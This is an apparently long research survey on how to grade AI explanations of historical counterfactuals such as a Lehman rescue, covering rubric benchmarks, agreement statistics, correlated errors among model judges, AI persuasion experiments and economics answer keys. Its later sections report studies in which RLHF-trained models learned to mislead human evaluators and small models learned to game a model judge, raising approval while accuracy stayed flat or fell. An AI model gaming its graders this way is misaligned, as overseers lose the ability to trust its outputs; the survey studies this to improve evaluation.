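Writing a good rubric takes specialists a long time. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test about the Chinese imperial examinations, which selected officials for some 1,300 years. Historians wrote 400 questions with model answers and 10,891 criteria, about 27 per question. A second historian reviewed every question, and a third settled disagreements. About 59% of the criteria concern the organisation of facts, and 7% concern reasoning from evidence. The historians discarded questions that were too contested for stable criteria. This makes the marking consistent, but it would also exclude a dispute like the one over Lehman.

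Gao and colleagues compared six candidate model judges with historians on 50 sampled answers, then used a model judge to mark the rest. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, developers should report whether anyone has validated a model judge in this way. For human panels, they should report the number of graders, how they recruited and trained them, and how well the graders agreed.

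### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It flatters the graders when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each kept their usual proportion of "yes" and "no" verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

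The choice of statistic can change the conclusion completely. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether comments in peer reviews were correct. On 568 comments by human reviewers, pairs of scientists agreed 84.7% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.12. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 83%, which is what two graders would get if each called roughly nine comments in ten correct:

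κ = (0.847 − 0.826) / (1 − 0.826) = 0.12.

Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement at about 17% in this case, and so gives 0.81. The usual labels class that as "almost perfect" agreement, although the same verdicts show only "slight" agreement on the other measure.

Historical judgement can be difficult even for specialists. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), three experts judged whether someone could plausibly have written AI-generated passages in 1914. They agreed 79.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.554, and often had to do extra research before deciding. The researchers concluded that the approach had "worked poorly". Those experts could consult real writing from 1914, but graders of counterfactuals have no equivalent record to check.

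### Why agreement is not accuracy

None of these statistics measures whether a verdict is correct, so a panel whose members share a mistaken belief can still score perfectly. A rubric can make this problem worse when it rewards qualities found in both true and false explanations.

Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, gave eight language models the Polish school-leaving exams in history from 2023 to 2025. The answers were scored by the official marking scheme, and an experienced examiner checked the scores. Some essay topics called for an argument against a stated thesis. The models often defended the thesis instead, and GPT-5.4 failed to argue against it in two thirds of its attempts. Essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 points out of 15, and those that took the right side averaged 14.69. Nearly all the essays scored close to the maximum, which left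 little room for a difference. Even so, taking the wrong side barely lowered an essay's score, and examiners who followed this scheme faithfully would agree on those marks.

The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that three leading AI systems, grading more than 750 student essays, matched human markers' degree class only about half the time. They often misjudged the best and worst essays and rewarded "style over substance". Irrelevant details can also sway a model judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers, then asked again with the order swapped. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the steadier judges, changed its verdict in 14.7% of cases.

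### Have historians or economists graded AI explanations?

There appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 in which historians or economists graded AI explanations of a one-off event without knowing who wrote them. In the test by Gao and colleagues, historians wrote the criteria but a model applied them. *Generative AI and History in 2025* describes a historian's trial of ChatGPT's "Deep Research" feature on their own specialty, the history of the American state. A specialist notices errors that others would miss, but this was one person who knew that an AI system had written the text.

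In economics, models have graded AI papers against human ones, with conflicting results. The APE project at the University of Zurich had AI systems write 912 papers evaluating policies, and a model judge compared them with articles from two leading journals. The human articles won 82.9% of the contests, according to Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*. Li then had a model of the same family score how well each study was carried out. The AI papers fell furthest behind in analysing mechanisms, meaning why a policy had its effect. Serafin Grundl obtained the opposite ranking, as Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) reports. AI systems and economists worked on the same causal questions and reached similar median estimates, but every model reviewer ranked the economists last. Both rankings may be right, since articles from top journals are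 a harder standard than submissions to a set task, but neither shows which papers identified the causes correctly.

Researchers in the natural sciences have come closer to the missing study. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), 21 experts with PhDs reviewed 300 AI solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems without knowing which model had written them. The experts looked for solutions that bypassed the reasoning a problem was meant to test, for instance by guessing an answer and checking that it fitted, and found such shortcuts in 35.2% of them. A single model judge agreed with the experts 71.6% of the time, though a judge that never reported a shortcut would have agreed about 65% of the time. A panel of models that did not judge their own work reached 75.4% but missed about four in ten of the shortcuts. Only one expert labelled each solution, so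 the study did not measure how often experts agreed with each other.

Historians could borrow this design by giving specialists anonymous explanations that all name a well-established cause, and asking whether the evidence in each explanation supports that cause. If two specialists graded each explanation, historians could also measure how much the specialists agree.

### WhatIfBench

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents WhatIfBench, the most detailed attempt so far to grade long counterfactual answers. Its questions come from public websites such as Quora and an alternate history forum. Wang and colleagues kept 220 of 611 candidates, of which 113 concern science and technology, 79 the humanities and social sciences, and 28 a mix of the two. One is what would have happened if the United States had used female combat pilots in the Second World War. Such questions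 have no single correct answer, so Wang and colleagues grade the reasoning instead of the conclusion.

Their grading system, PRISM, uses GPT-5.4 as its judge. It first divides an answer into separate claims and draws arrows between them, producing a graph of what the answer presents as leading to what. It then looks only at the causal arrows and decides for each one, yes or no, whether the text of the answer explicitly supports it. The process score is the share that pass:

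process score = supported causal links / all causal links.

The judge also reads the whole answer against a rubric written for that question and gives 1 to 10 points on each criterion. With n criteria,

rubric score = total points / 10n.

The final score is the average of the two, on a scale from 0 to 100.

One answer to the question about pilots predicted a modest military benefit and a much larger effect on American society. It received 3 points for explaining what earlier change could have made the policy possible, 5 for how the armed forces would have integrated the women, 6 for military effects, 6 for consequences at home, and 5 for handling uncertainty and comparisons. The total was 25 of 50 points, or a rubric score of 50 out of 100. One of the judge's criticisms was that the answer never mentioned the Soviet women who flew in combat. To use invented figures, if 26 of the answer's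 40 causal links had passed, the process score would have been 65 and the final score 57.5.

Wang and colleagues tested six models, which newer ones have since overtaken.

| Model | Process score, humanities and social sciences | Rubric score, humanities and social sciences | Final score, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.38 | 61.98 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.72 | 52.02 | 59.11 |
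| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.28 | 50.61 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49.53 | 52.74 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.42 | 43.17 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 49.63 | 46.93 | 51.99 |

All six models had higher process scores on science and technology, where GPT-5.5 reached 72.77. Among answers with a final score below 60, the most common failure for every model was a causal gap, meaning a link that the text did not support or a missing step between cause and effect. Gaps appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Weak answers also left out mechanisms, stopped partway through long chains of consequences, or strayed from the premise. For example, an answer that was supposed to assume Lehman had been rescued might describe the panic that followed its actual bankruptcy.

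PRISM imitates human graders fairly well. Its final scores had a correlation of 0.83 with those of people who graded the same answers, compared with 0.94 between one person and another. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores rose and fell exactly together. Three people checked the graphs and accepted between 89% and 92% of the arrows.

### What a false story would score

The process score measures whether an answer states its causal links clearly, so an answer with false links can still score well. For example, an answer might say that because the Fed rescued Lehman, investors trusted every bank again; because they trusted the banks, house prices stopped falling; and because house prices stopped falling, there was no recession. Few economists would believe this, but it could score 100 because it states each link outright. A more careful answer that leaves a true link for the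 reader to infer would lose marks, because PRISM's instructions forbid the judge to fill gaps from its own knowledge of history. Wang and colleagues say that the process score does not settle what is causally true in the real world.

The rubric offers some protection by capping the average mark at 6 out of 10 if the judge finds a major factual error. But an answer with a process score of 100 and a capped rubric score of 60 would still have a final score of 80, well above GPT-5.5's 64.62. The cap also applies only if the judge recognises the error, and a false claim about what would have happened otherwise may not contradict any known fact.

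Wang and colleagues also tested whether PRISM scores depend on answer length, restating the question or the choice of judge. Length made little difference, as GPT-5.5 scored 64.62 with its ordinary answers, 65.21 when told to write longer ones and 65.58 when told to write shorter ones. Answers that merely restated the question scored 6.04, close to the lowest possible score, so sounding relevant is not enough to score well. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, the six models kept the same order and their final scores moved by 0.63 points on average. These results make it unlikely that PRISM simply rewards long answers or favours models from the judge's own company. They don't show that PRISM would detect a false cause, since both judges followed the same instructions about what to look for.

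A further experiment suggests that presentation affects the process score. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 prompts designed for counterfactual questions. With one prompt, CoIn, its process score in the humanities and social sciences rose from 57.38 to 69.60, while its rubric score fell from 61.98 to 61.15. The prompt may have improved the model's reasoning about history, or it may only have led the model to spell out its links more fully. The process score does not distinguish between these possibilities. A more direct test would replace true links in an answer with false ones, keep the wording equally clear, and check whether the score fell.

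### Why more judges help less than expected

Adding judges seems an obvious remedy for the mistakes of one. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 90% of the time. Judges who tend to be wrong about the same answers gain much less. The effective number of independent judges is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, they are always wrong together. The formula comes from survey statistics. The average of n independent scores, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/n. With correlated scores the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, as large as if there were only n_eff independent scores.

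Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.7 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.7), or about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

| Error correlation r | 3 judges | 9 judges | 21 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 21 | none |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

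The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent judges. On two similar tests, the best single model beat the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

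Asking one model several times is worse still. Yang and colleagues formed juries by repeatedly sampling the same model on a deliberately difficult test. The correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

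Mixed juries sometimes help. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and instructions as judges. Together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but their combined verdict was better than any single judge's. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new set of instructions. Elsewhere the gains have been tiny. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), combining the best small models in juries of three raised accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, from about 89%.

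Model judges can still share errors when they grade with a rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary model judges with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities and writes no reasoning. On all seven sets of answers graded mainly by level, such as essays and dialogues, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human graders. The other judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident wrong verdicts on those sets, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. No jury in the study was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

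All these studies used tasks where human labels could serve as the correct answer. When a panel grades explanations of the Lehman crisis, nobody knows how correlated its errors are, because nobody knows which verdicts are wrong. The correlation could well be high, since model judges were probably trained on many of the same books and articles about the crisis. If most of those sources overstate what a rescue would have achieved, nine judges may all approve an answer that does the same. A model trained to score well with one judge might also learn to score well with the rest, and voting after a debate would not make the judges' errors independent.

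Human panels are more varied. Kohli estimated that ten human graders were equivalent to four to six independent ones, though on a historical question they would all know how the events ended. Evaluators can measure error correlations on cases with known answers and choose judges who make different mistakes. They can also give judges different evidence, for instance by having one check the quotations against the original documents while the others read only the answer.

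## Experiments on how convincing wrong explanations are

Researchers measure how often false explanations convince people or model judges by asking them to assess claims that the researchers can check, such as quiz answers, conspiracy theories and computer programs. Other experiments measure how far AI systems can move people's opinions on political questions, which often have no correct answer.

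### Why a detailed story persuades

As in Lebow's warning about chains of events, a story can become more convincing as it grows longer, although an added detail can never raise its probability. The probability that A and B are both true is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

and since P(B | A) is at most 1, the result is at most P(A). Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that the recession would have been milder if the US authorities had rescued Lehman. If it had been milder, there is a 60% chance that continued lending by money market funds would have been the main reason. If that is right too, there is a 50% chance that Congress would have approved a smaller rescue fund. The whole story then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15%. A reader who finds it more believable than the bare claim of a milder recession, which still has a probability of 50%, has made a mistake.

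Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In their best-known example, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. In another experiment, participants ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman by probability. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above the finding that he was a drug addict. When it was that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did, although this version excludes every other motive.

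Professional forecasters at a congress in 1982 also gave two events together a higher probability than one of them alone. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and its average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and its average was 0.47%. Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent. The mention of Poland may have alerted the second group to a real danger, but if so, the first group had overlooked that danger and set its estimate too low.

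Critics have also argued that some people interpret the question differently than the researchers meant it, for instance by taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. People make the error much less often when they estimate numbers of cases instead of probabilities. Yet Tversky and Kahneman also found the error when participants chose between bets on rolls of a die, where no one had to interpret the word "probability".

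The rule applies to guesses that an explanation adds to its claim. A documented detail, like the memo in the earlier example about the Fed's motives, can be evidence and make an explanation more probable. Tversky and Kahneman remark that a lawyer who guesses at an unknown motive may strengthen a case by making it more coherent, even though the guess can only lower the case's probability. An AI system could likewise make its explanation more convincing by adding a plausible motive for a Fed official.

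### Persuasion on political questions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes AI persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model that tried to change their minds. The models argued for positions that were largely matters of value, but they supported them with factual claims, and the researchers checked more than 466,000 of these.

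Supplying many facts and much evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The number of checkable claims per conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions tested.

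The more persuasive versions also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims probably weren't what made these versions persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

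Models were also 41 to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Graders who question an AI system about its explanation may therefore be easier to convince than graders who only read it.

AI systems can now persuade people better than skilled humans can, at least in writing. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. The debaters chose ten positions on British policy, again mostly matters of value. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. A separate experiment tested giving to charity, which also has no correct answer. An AI system raised donations by about three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

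The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they gave. When the researchers limited them to human message length and writing speed, they were only as persuasive as debaters with extra coaching, and they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims.

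Listeners were poor at noticing errors. Their sense that a speaker had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the speaker's claims that were inaccurate. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but this fading is little help to a grader who gives a mark immediately after reading.

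Persuasion is much weaker when the subject seldom comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 people who used a specially built chatbot. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally. Whether to introduce such a payment is partly a question of values. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while the eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

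One reason is that 40% of the people in the covert group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. But this explains only part of the difference. The covert arguments shifted attitudes on the study's main scale by an average of 0.034 standard deviations. If they had no effect on the people who never encountered them, the average for everyone else was 0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057, about a sixth of the 0.36 for an open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracy. For explanations of past events, however, the open conversation is the closer comparison, because someone who asks a chatbot why the 2008 crisis happened has already raised the subject and wants to hear an argument.

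### Arguing for answers known to be false

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz to test whether true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, which experiments on political opinions can't show. Quiz takers chose between two answers to each question and earned money for being right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a person paid to persuade, argued for the correct answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

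| Persuader | Quiz takers who agreed when the persuader was right | Quiz takers who agreed when the persuader was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% |
| Paid human | 85% | 35% |

The truth had a large advantage, though part of it may reflect what the quiz takers already knew. Even so, Claude's wrong answers succeeded almost half the time. If Claude argued for equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the proportion of accepted answers that were right would be

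0.89 / (0.89 + 0.46) = 66%.

An evaluator who started at 50% and learned only that a quiz taker had accepted Claude's answer should therefore move to 66%.

The advantage disappeared in experiments on conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants named a theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated 91% of these theories as false. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued either for or against the theory. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against. However, arguments against the theories more often changed belief by 40 points or more.

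The standard version of GPT-4o produced similar results. Three of four newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for a theory. The fourth, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

Some of these theories are false explanations of one-off events. Participants' beliefs changed most on the theory that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were an "inside job". Participants had all chosen theories they were unsure about, so people with firm views might be harder to persuade. But many readers of an AI explanation of the Lehman crisis will also be unsure.

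### Training that raises approval without correctness

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models what to argue for. A model can also become more convincing without such instructions if its developers train it to win approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

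*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback on small models that are now far out of date. The models answered questions about long texts and wrote programs, and human evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each result was correct. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31% to 46% on programs and from 43% to 58% in one version of the reading task. In that version, the share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41% to 65%.

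Approval became weaker evidence as a result. Suppose that half of the answers are correct and that evaluators approve 80% of correct answers both before and after training (both figures are invented). The probability that an approved answer is correct is then

- before training: 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.41) = 66%
- after training: 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.65) = 55%

The evaluators might have caught more errors with more time. The correct answers to the reading questions came from people who had no time limit.

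Model judges have the same weakness. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, rewarding solutions that a model judge considered correct. The judge did not see the right answer. The table shows four of the twelve combinations of judge and model, before and after 150 steps of training.

| Judge | Size of trained model (parameters) | Accepted before | Accepted after | Correct before | Correct after |
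|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 billion | 66% | 78% | 61% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5 billion | 57% | 91% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 78% | 99% | 61% | 43% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5 billion | 62% | 100% | 33% | 2% |

Acceptance rose in all eleven combinations for which Wang recorded it, but accuracy did not clearly improve in any of the twelve. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. The smaller model did not clearly improve under either reward, so the judges alone can't explain its lack of improvement.

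More accurate judges were generally fooled less often. Late in training, the best one accepted about half of the wrong solutions, while the others accepted 76% to 99%. These judges and models were far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to those systems. But the same risk exists whenever a model learns from a judge that cannot reliably recognise errors.

### Why one-off events are the hard case

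Wen and Wang detected the gap between approval and correctness because they had answer keys. Without the last two columns of the table, all four training runs would look successful. Errors in programs and proofs can also be found after grading, because a faulty program eventually crashes or gives a wrong result, and another mathematician or a proof-checking program can find the invalid step in a false proof. No such test can expose a false account of what would have happened if Lehman had been rescued. A developer who trained a model on ratings of such accounts could see approval rise for years without learning whether the accounts had become more accurate.

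Liu and colleagues found that people became less willing to follow Claude over the course of the quiz, apparently because they had noticed that it was unreliable. Someone who accepts a false account of 2008 has no such chance to learn from the system's mistakes.

Looking for more information doesn't necessarily help. In an experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, participants knew that an AI system was right most of the time but not always. After researching its answers online, they became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A reader who looks up an AI explanation of the Lehman crisis may likewise find articles that tell the same story and take them as confirmation. (In another of their experiments, reading arguments for both answers helped people when the system was wrong, an idea that debate between AI systems develops further.)

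### Does persuasion through evidence favour the truth?

One reply to these worries is that AI systems persuade mainly by giving evidence, and that true claims usually have more good evidence behind them than false ones. If so, people who change their minds are mostly learning something. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support the first part of this reply, since facts persuaded people more than storytelling or moral appeals did. The quiz supports the second part, because right answers were much easier to argue for than wrong ones.

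In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief in conspiracy theories by about 5 points when arguing for them, compared with about 12 without the instruction. When arguing against them, it lowered belief by about 11 points rather than 13, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In some conversations the model stopped defending the theory and argued against it. In the earlier experiments, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims left participants believing the theories less than they had at the start.

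But people in these experiments responded to anything that looked like evidence. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. GPT-4o became less effective at promoting conspiracy theories because it was instructed to avoid falsehoods and had enough factual knowledge to do so, not because participants got better at spotting them.

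Accurate facts can also support a false conclusion. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by about 11 points with the standard GPT-4o, and by 5 points when the model was told to be truthful. A model can select true facts that seem suspicious and leave out the context that explains them.

This matters especially for Lehman because opposing accounts can both rely on real findings. One writer can cite Ball's evidence on Lehman's collateral and point to the panic that followed its bankruptcy. Another can cite the financial system's shortage of capital and conclude that a rescue would only have delayed the crisis. An AI system told to make only accurate claims could still write either account, and a fact-checker might find nothing to correct.

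The number of facts in an explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether it is true. Facts that fit a rival account equally well, like the cold pizza in the earlier example, don't change the odds between the two accounts, however many there are. They could still make an account much more persuasive. Evaluators can reduce this effect by comparing explanations of similar length with similar numbers of factual claims.

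## Comparison with published estimates of policy effects

Economists have estimated the effects of thousands of policies, and evaluators can use these estimates as an answer key. An evaluator describes a policy to an AI system without revealing the result, then asks whether the policy raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference. The evaluator marks the answer correct only if it matches the published finding, so eloquence doesn't affect the score.

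### Where the answer key comes from

The best estimates come from randomised trials. Where a trial is impossible, economists look for natural experiments. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a place that adopted a policy with the change over the same period in a similar place that did not. If employment rose by 1% in a state that raised its minimum wage and fell by 2% in the state next door, the estimated effect is 1 − (−2) = 3 percentage points. Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as the exam mark needed for a scholarship. The instrumental variables method uses something that makes people more likely to receive a treatment but affects the outcome only through that treatment. For example, a study of how military service affects later earnings can use a draft lottery.

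All three methods depend on assumptions. Difference-in-differences, for example, assumes that employment in the two states would have changed by the same amount if neither had raised its minimum wage. The answer key therefore consists of careful estimates, some of which are probably wrong.

### Carrying a finding into the wrong setting

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025; test revised October 2026) collects 10,490 effects from 2,595 studies in leading economics and finance journals. Language models extracted the effects and filtered out doubtful ones. Three economics professors then checked a sample and approved 86.6% of the sampled effects that had passed the filter. Each effect is labeled positive, negative, not statistically significant, or mixed. "Mixed" usually means that the effect differed between groups.

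In the first task, a model reads a description of the setting and predicts the label. Gemini 3 Flash had the best score on economics questions, 83.9%. Across the tasks, models were right about 78% of positive effects but only 19% of non-significant ones. A model that seldom answers "it made little difference" could be a poor guide to Lehman, since Rogoff and others hold that rescuing the bank would have changed little.

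In the second task, the model also receives the result of a comparable study from elsewhere. For example, given that higher subsidies increased the take-up of insurance in a Chinese province, it must predict their effect in an American insurance scheme. The two studies agreed on the direction of the effect in 291 of the 415 pairs and reported different results in the other 124. Lee and colleagues also tested the models without the first finding and with an unrelated one in its place. The table shows the average accuracy of 19 models.

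| Information about other studies | Accuracy when the two findings agree | Accuracy when they differ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 55.8% |
| An unrelated finding | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| The comparable finding | 87.7% | 44.3% |

The unrelated finding lowered scores by about 4 points in both columns, perhaps because it distracted the models. The comparable finding raised scores when it pointed the right way and lowered them when it did not, so the models were relying on it without properly checking whether it applied. The average score over all 415 pairs, 74.75%, hides this problem. Copying the first finding every time would have scored 70.1%.

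In the third task, Lee and colleagues gave the models a false version of the first finding. Average accuracy was 63.7% for closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and 50.1% for open models, which anyone can download. When several GPT-5 and Claude models reasoned for longer, their accuracy on a sample of these questions fell by an average of 9.7 percentage points, because they followed the false finding more often. Three economists each tried ten of the questions and averaged 23.3%, but this test was too small to show whether people do better or worse than models.

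Some models show this tendency less than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 80.6% of the pairs with different findings, and newer models may do better. But any analyst of a one-off event can easily make the same mistake. An AI system may assume, for example, that rescuing Lehman would have worked as well as rescuing Bear Stearns did. An evaluator can test for this by asking about Lehman with and without a reminder of Bear Stearns, and checking whether the system gives a reason for treating the two cases alike.

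### Findings that favour government or markets

The same collection of effects can show whether models make more mistakes in one political direction. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had four language models state, without seeing the published finding, which effect a supporter of government intervention would expect and which a supporter of free markets would expect. On the minimum wage, for instance, the market view predicts less hiring, while the interventionist view predicts that employment will not fall. The two expectations differed for 1,056 effects. The published finding matched the interventionist expectation in 507 of these, the market expectation in 371, and neither in the rest.

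Closed models were right about 72.5% of the findings that favoured intervention and 64.1% of those that favoured markets, a gap of 8.5 points before rounding. For open models the figures were 66.1% and 51.9%, a gap of 14.2 points. Of the 20 models, 17 were more accurate on findings that favoured intervention, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more accurate on those that favoured markets. The gap varied by subject, from 20.2 points in health care to 1.0 in trade.

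The gap may exist because the market findings were harder to predict. To check, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, then compared 352 findings from each side, matched by subject and rating. The average gap across all models shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. A model's rating is a crude measure of difficulty, but difficulty could explain the remaining gap only if it differed in some way the rating missed.

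The gap could reflect political leaning, but it could also arise if the models have simply learned which way studies usually come out. Among the findings that matched one side, about 58% favoured intervention, and among the models' predictions that matched one side, about 60% did. Suppose a model knows half of the answers and guesses the others, choosing the interventionist answer 60% of the time. It will correctly predict 0.5 + 0.5 × 60% = 80% of the findings that favour intervention and 0.5 + 0.5 × 40% = 70% of those that favour markets. This 10-point gap is close to the one observed and requires no political preference.

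The source of the gap makes little difference to a reader. Saving Lehman would have been a large government intervention, and a model with this tendency is more likely to be wrong about it if intervention would in fact have failed. The reader would probably take the model's answer as a neutral summary of the evidence. Nobody could detect the tendency from a single explanation, but comparing many answers with published findings can reveal it.

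### Findings that contradict intuition

Some policies have effects that few people would guess. When daycare centres began fining parents for late pickups, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), the independent researcher Yanjie He tested four models on 40 policy findings, of which 21 were counter-intuitive, 13 obvious and 6 ambiguous. Each model answered every question ten times under each of five sets of instructions, for a total of 8,000 trials.

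Fourteen of the questions needed only a yes or no, and the models got 98.7% of those right. The other 26 required a direction (increase, decrease or no significant change), so a random guess would be right a third of the time. The table gives the accuracy on these directional questions.

| Instructions | All directional questions | Counter-intuitive ones |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 72.0% | 70.0% |
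| Answer as an experienced econometrician | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| Reason step by step | 93.1% | 83.8% |
| Fill in a detailed template of causes and confounders | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| Plain question plus an invented consensus of analysts that the policy had no effect | 34.2% | 41.6% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 points on obvious findings but by only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. Yanjie He suggests that the reasoning often starts from the intuitive answer and later steps only partly correct it. Yet across all instructions combined, the models did about as well on counter-intuitive directional questions (69%) as on obvious ones (68%). Whether a finding is intuitive may affect how much reasoning helps, but it doesn't seem to explain which questions the models got wrong.

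The invented consensus has a larger effect, and one that is easier to interpret. One false sentence about what analysts believe lowered accuracy from 72% to roughly chance. People often include such sentences in their questions without meaning to mislead, for instance by asking why economists agree that Lehman's failure was a minor cause of the recession. An evaluator should therefore ask the question neutrally, then repeat it with a false consensus in each direction.

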